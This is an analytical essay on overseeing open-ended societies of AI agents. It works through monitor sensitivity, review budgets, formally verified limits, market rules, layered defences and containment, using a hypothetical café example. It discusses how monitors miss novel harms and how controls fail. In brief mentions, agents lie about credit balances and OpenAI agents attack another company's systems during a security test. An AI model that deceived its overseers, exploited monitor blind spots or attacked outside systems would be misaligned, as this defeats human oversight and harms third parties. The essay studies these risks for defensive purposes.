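A monitor that keeps learning could, in principle, recover from the drop to 60%. But if people label only the artifacts it flags, the 40 it misses never enter its training data, and it gets better only at recognising the kinds it already catches. It needs examples from other sources, such as random samples, searches for failures, and complaints from diners in the next town.

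Sheth and colleagues also suggest that such overseers adjust their uncertainty thresholds as exploration proceeds. An overseer could send everything unfamiliar to people for review, but in an open-ended society that may be a lot. If 30% of a week's 10,000 artifacts are unlike anything before them, people have 3,000 to review. If the overseer instead learns to treat the unfamiliar as normal, it may drift along with the agents, as an evolving alignment mechanism can.

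Another proposal is to use AI systems to simulate where current developments might lead, so that people can act before the harm is irreversible. The designers could make 30 copies of the village and run each a week ahead of the real one. If newcomers lose their tables in 28 of them, the designers have good reason to step in now. The forecast is of little use if the copies all develop differently. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which researchers split a running search into several copies with different random seeds and measure how far they diverge. This would show how far ahead forecasting is worthwhile.

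### Staying close to what is safe

Limits are meant to prevent harmful artifacts rather than catch them afterwards. One option is to accept a new behaviour only if it is within a small distance ε of a known safe behaviour. Some methods of this kind estimate the safety of an untried action from similar actions already tried, and try it only if even a pessimistic estimate is acceptable.

This works if similar behaviours are similarly safe, but similar texts often are not. "Newcomers may now book tables" and "Newcomers may not book tables" differ by one letter. Sheth and colleagues suggest that LLM judges could estimate novelty and risk in such cases. A judge would probably distinguish these two sentences, but it could still miss the risk in a rule whose harm depends on how agents use it.

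The designers also have to decide whether the set of safe behaviour can grow. Suppose the village starts with a safe rule that reserves five tables for newcomers, and ε allows a change of one table. The agents reduce the number to four. If nothing bad happens and that rule joins the safe set, they can then try three, and this gradual drift can leave newcomers with no reserved tables after five such steps. If the safe set stays fixed, the agents can never go below four, but the village will eventually run out of noticeably new rules to try and stop being open-ended. The designers could let the set grow but never allow fewer than three reserved tables, although this protects only against a harm they already know how to measure.

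Some things are too dangerous to try even once. A robot that tests a bad way of walking may break, and a recipe for a virus is dangerous as soon as someone can read it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for this problem, in which a search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without testing one that crashes into a wall. They report no results.

### Budgets and fixed rules

A complexity or novelty budget limits how much can change at once, so that reviewers can keep up. Limiting each artifact separately doesn't achieve much, because a harmful rule can be as short as "no newcomers" and a complicated institution can consist of many simple notices. TerraLingua's agents, for example, built long lineages out of short artifacts.

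It makes more sense to tie the village's total output to its reviewers' capacity. If they can handle 600 cases a week and the monitor flags 5.85% of artifacts, the village can produce about 10,250 artifacts a week, and the rest must wait. But the designers shouldn't recalculate this limit automatically. When the monitor's sensitivity drops to 60%, it flags only 5.55% of artifacts, so the same formula would raise the limit to about 10,800 just when the village needs closer supervision.

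A fixed rule's reliability depends on what enforces it. An agent can lose a rule that exists only in its prompt, and a persuasive agent may talk an LLM judge into an exception. Neither problem arises if the program that carries out agents' actions enforces the rule. But that program can only enforce what it can check. It can reject an agent's third booking of the week, but it can't tell whether the agent treated a newcomer fairly.

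### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues describe speed, novelty and safety as an "Impossible Triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. A weaker version is plausible. Reviewers have limited time and unfamiliar artifacts are harder to judge, so if a society produces more artifacts, or stranger ones, and nothing else changes, more harmful ones will probably pass review.

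But other things can change. Suppose the designers install a monitor that catches 98% of harmful artifacts and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless ones, while the village doubles its output:

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts per week | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful artifacts | 100 | 200 |
| Total for people to review | 585 | 592 |
| Harmful artifacts missed | 10 | 4 |

The village is now both faster and safer, and its inventions can be just as novel as before. The trade-off does hold for a system at the frontier, where by definition nobody can improve one of the three without giving up some of another. But Sheth and colleagues do not show that real systems are at the frontier.

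Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. A system can therefore grow quickly and be insecure, but without a slower-growing registry for comparison, we can't tell whether slower growth would have made this one secure. If the developers could have fixed some of the vulnerabilities without slowing down, OpenClaw was not at the frontier of the trade-off between speed and security.

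Their practical advice is sound and doesn't depend on the triangle. They want designers to state how they balance speed, novelty and safety, and to allow more exploration in games than in drug discovery.

### Limits with a mathematical proof

Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Emergence AI, the company behind Emergence World, believe "formally verified safety architectures must become a foundational layer" of autonomous systems. Formal verification means writing down exactly what a program must do and proving mathematically that it does so for every input the proof covers. Testers might try the café's booking software on 10,000 sequences of requests, but a proof could cover every possible sequence, including those the agents haven't thought of yet. This makes formal verification especially attractive for an open-ended society.

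However, the proof covers only the software and the written requirement. If the designers prove that the software always reserves three tables for accounts registered to outsiders, agents could still register false accounts or threaten the outsiders who come. In the Claude world, a verified ledger could have stopped agents from spending credits they didn't have, but not from lying about their balances. Threats and lies are also much harder to define exactly than a reserved table.

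Emergence AI has a commercial interest in recommending verified limits. Tech Monitor describes it as a company that builds AI agents and systems to coordinate them for businesses, and its *Building Verified Autonomous Systems for Mission-Critical AI* promotes its own research lab for verified systems. Mishra, who interviewed the company's chief executive for Verdict, reports the company's finding that safeguards inside the model are not enough. I find that easier to accept than the recommendation, because the café can become overbooked without any agent misbehaving. Emergence World is weak evidence for verified limits, since Akkil and colleagues compared different models rather than worlds with and without those limits.

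This approach also has public funding. The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency, is building open-source tools to help AI agents produce formally verified artifacts. One of the programme's guiding questions is how to expand the range of systems that researchers can model formally, so the method's limits are still an open research question.

### Rules for markets and institutions

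Rules for a whole market could prevent some harms that no single agent causes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes such rules for economies in which AI agents trade with one another. One rule would give every user's agent an equal budget of a special currency for bidding on shared resources. In a simplified version with fixed prices, each of the village's 25 agents would get two tokens a week and pay one per booking. They could then take at most 50 of the café's 70 bookings, so everyone in the village could go twice and outsiders would still have 20.

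Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might bid more cleverly in real auctions, and that people without agents would need another way to have their preferences counted. Someone could also collect extra budgets by creating false identities, so the researchers suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. Agents would carry digitally signed credentials, which regulators could revoke if the agents broke the rules.

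Tomašev and colleagues describe an oversight system with three tiers. Automatic overseers enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity, a second automatic tier can temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and people decide the hardest cases. Freezing limits the damage while people review a case, which matters when agents trade faster than anyone can follow. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden market collapse. But a freeze can't stop what the first tier misses, and false alarms do more harm when they trigger a freeze. With the monitor described earlier, freezing every flagged artifact would block 495 harmless ones a week.

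They also propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. This suits cases like the overbooked café. But fining the village wouldn't compensate the diners unless the village had its own money, so a person or company would still need to be legally responsible for paying.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) combines market design with safeguards for individual agents, monitoring and regulation. It argues that these four layers would give robust protection if their failures were largely uncorrelated. If each layer misses 10% of harms and the layers fail independently, only one harm in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 5% of harms are of a new kind that every layer misses, at least one in 20 gets through, even though each layer on its own still misses only 10%. This could easily happen in an open-ended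 society, particularly if the agents and their overseers run on the same model.

None of this is ready for wide use. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots first, for example with agents that manage a university campus's energy grid.

### Is unpredictability welcome?

Chen and colleagues want designers of simulations to prioritise novelty and resilience, "embracing inherent unpredictability over the imposition of constraints". Separating research from deployment removes much of the apparent conflict with Sheth and colleagues, who demand safety first. If the village runs on an isolated computer, a cruel booking rule doesn't turn away any real diners, and forbidding it would hide something the researchers want to learn about. Sheth and colleagues say they are worried about unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible, not about creativity itself. The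 designers could therefore let the village invent freely in a closed simulation and add strict limits before it takes real bookings.

Sheth and colleagues call for safety before deployment in their title, but write in their position statement that the risks must be addressed "before further development". Taken literally, that could also delay the closed experiments needed to understand the risks, so the narrower demand for safety before deployment is easier to defend.

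Chen and colleagues include examples outside closed simulations, such as an agent that learns by using real websites. In an appendix that also covers robotics and healthcare, they say groups of LLM agents should be able to revise their ethical norms and strategic goals over time. In a hospital, such revisions would conflict with fixed rules. They propose safeguards in their roadmap but don't settle which of these revisions to block.

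Even research simulations release at least their results. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends giving agents outside data only through approved channels and having people check outputs before they affect real systems. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to arise when agents move from simulation to reality, because no simulation is fully accurate. They suggest practising this move by training agents in a rough simulation, then transferring them to a more realistic one that stands in for the real world. The village's agents could spend a few months in a more realistic simulated town before they deal with real diners.

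### Can anyone constrain such a system?

These limits might all fail. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the products of an open-ended search can be so far removed from its starting conditions that predicting the effect of even a small change may be intractable. Biological interventions have backfired before. Cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve, and "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. On the other hand, people bred wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations.

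Ecoffet and colleagues leave the question open. The fox breeders chose which animals reproduced in every generation, but nobody could do that with the toads after their release. This difference suggests that people can steer such a process while they control what gets copied and where it can go.

Sheth and colleagues consider a similar objection, with the added concern that limits strong enough to work might destroy the benefits of open-endedness. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad constraints on development. This answers the concern about overly restrictive limits but not the one about ineffective limits, because analysis can show that a limit fails without providing one that works.

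A better reply is that the designers can control whether the village can send email, spend money or change the program that enforces its limits, and they don't need to control everything it invents. These controls can fail, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a security test. But the sceptic's argument doesn't justify deploying a society without limits, because if the designers can't contain it, that is a reason not to deploy it.
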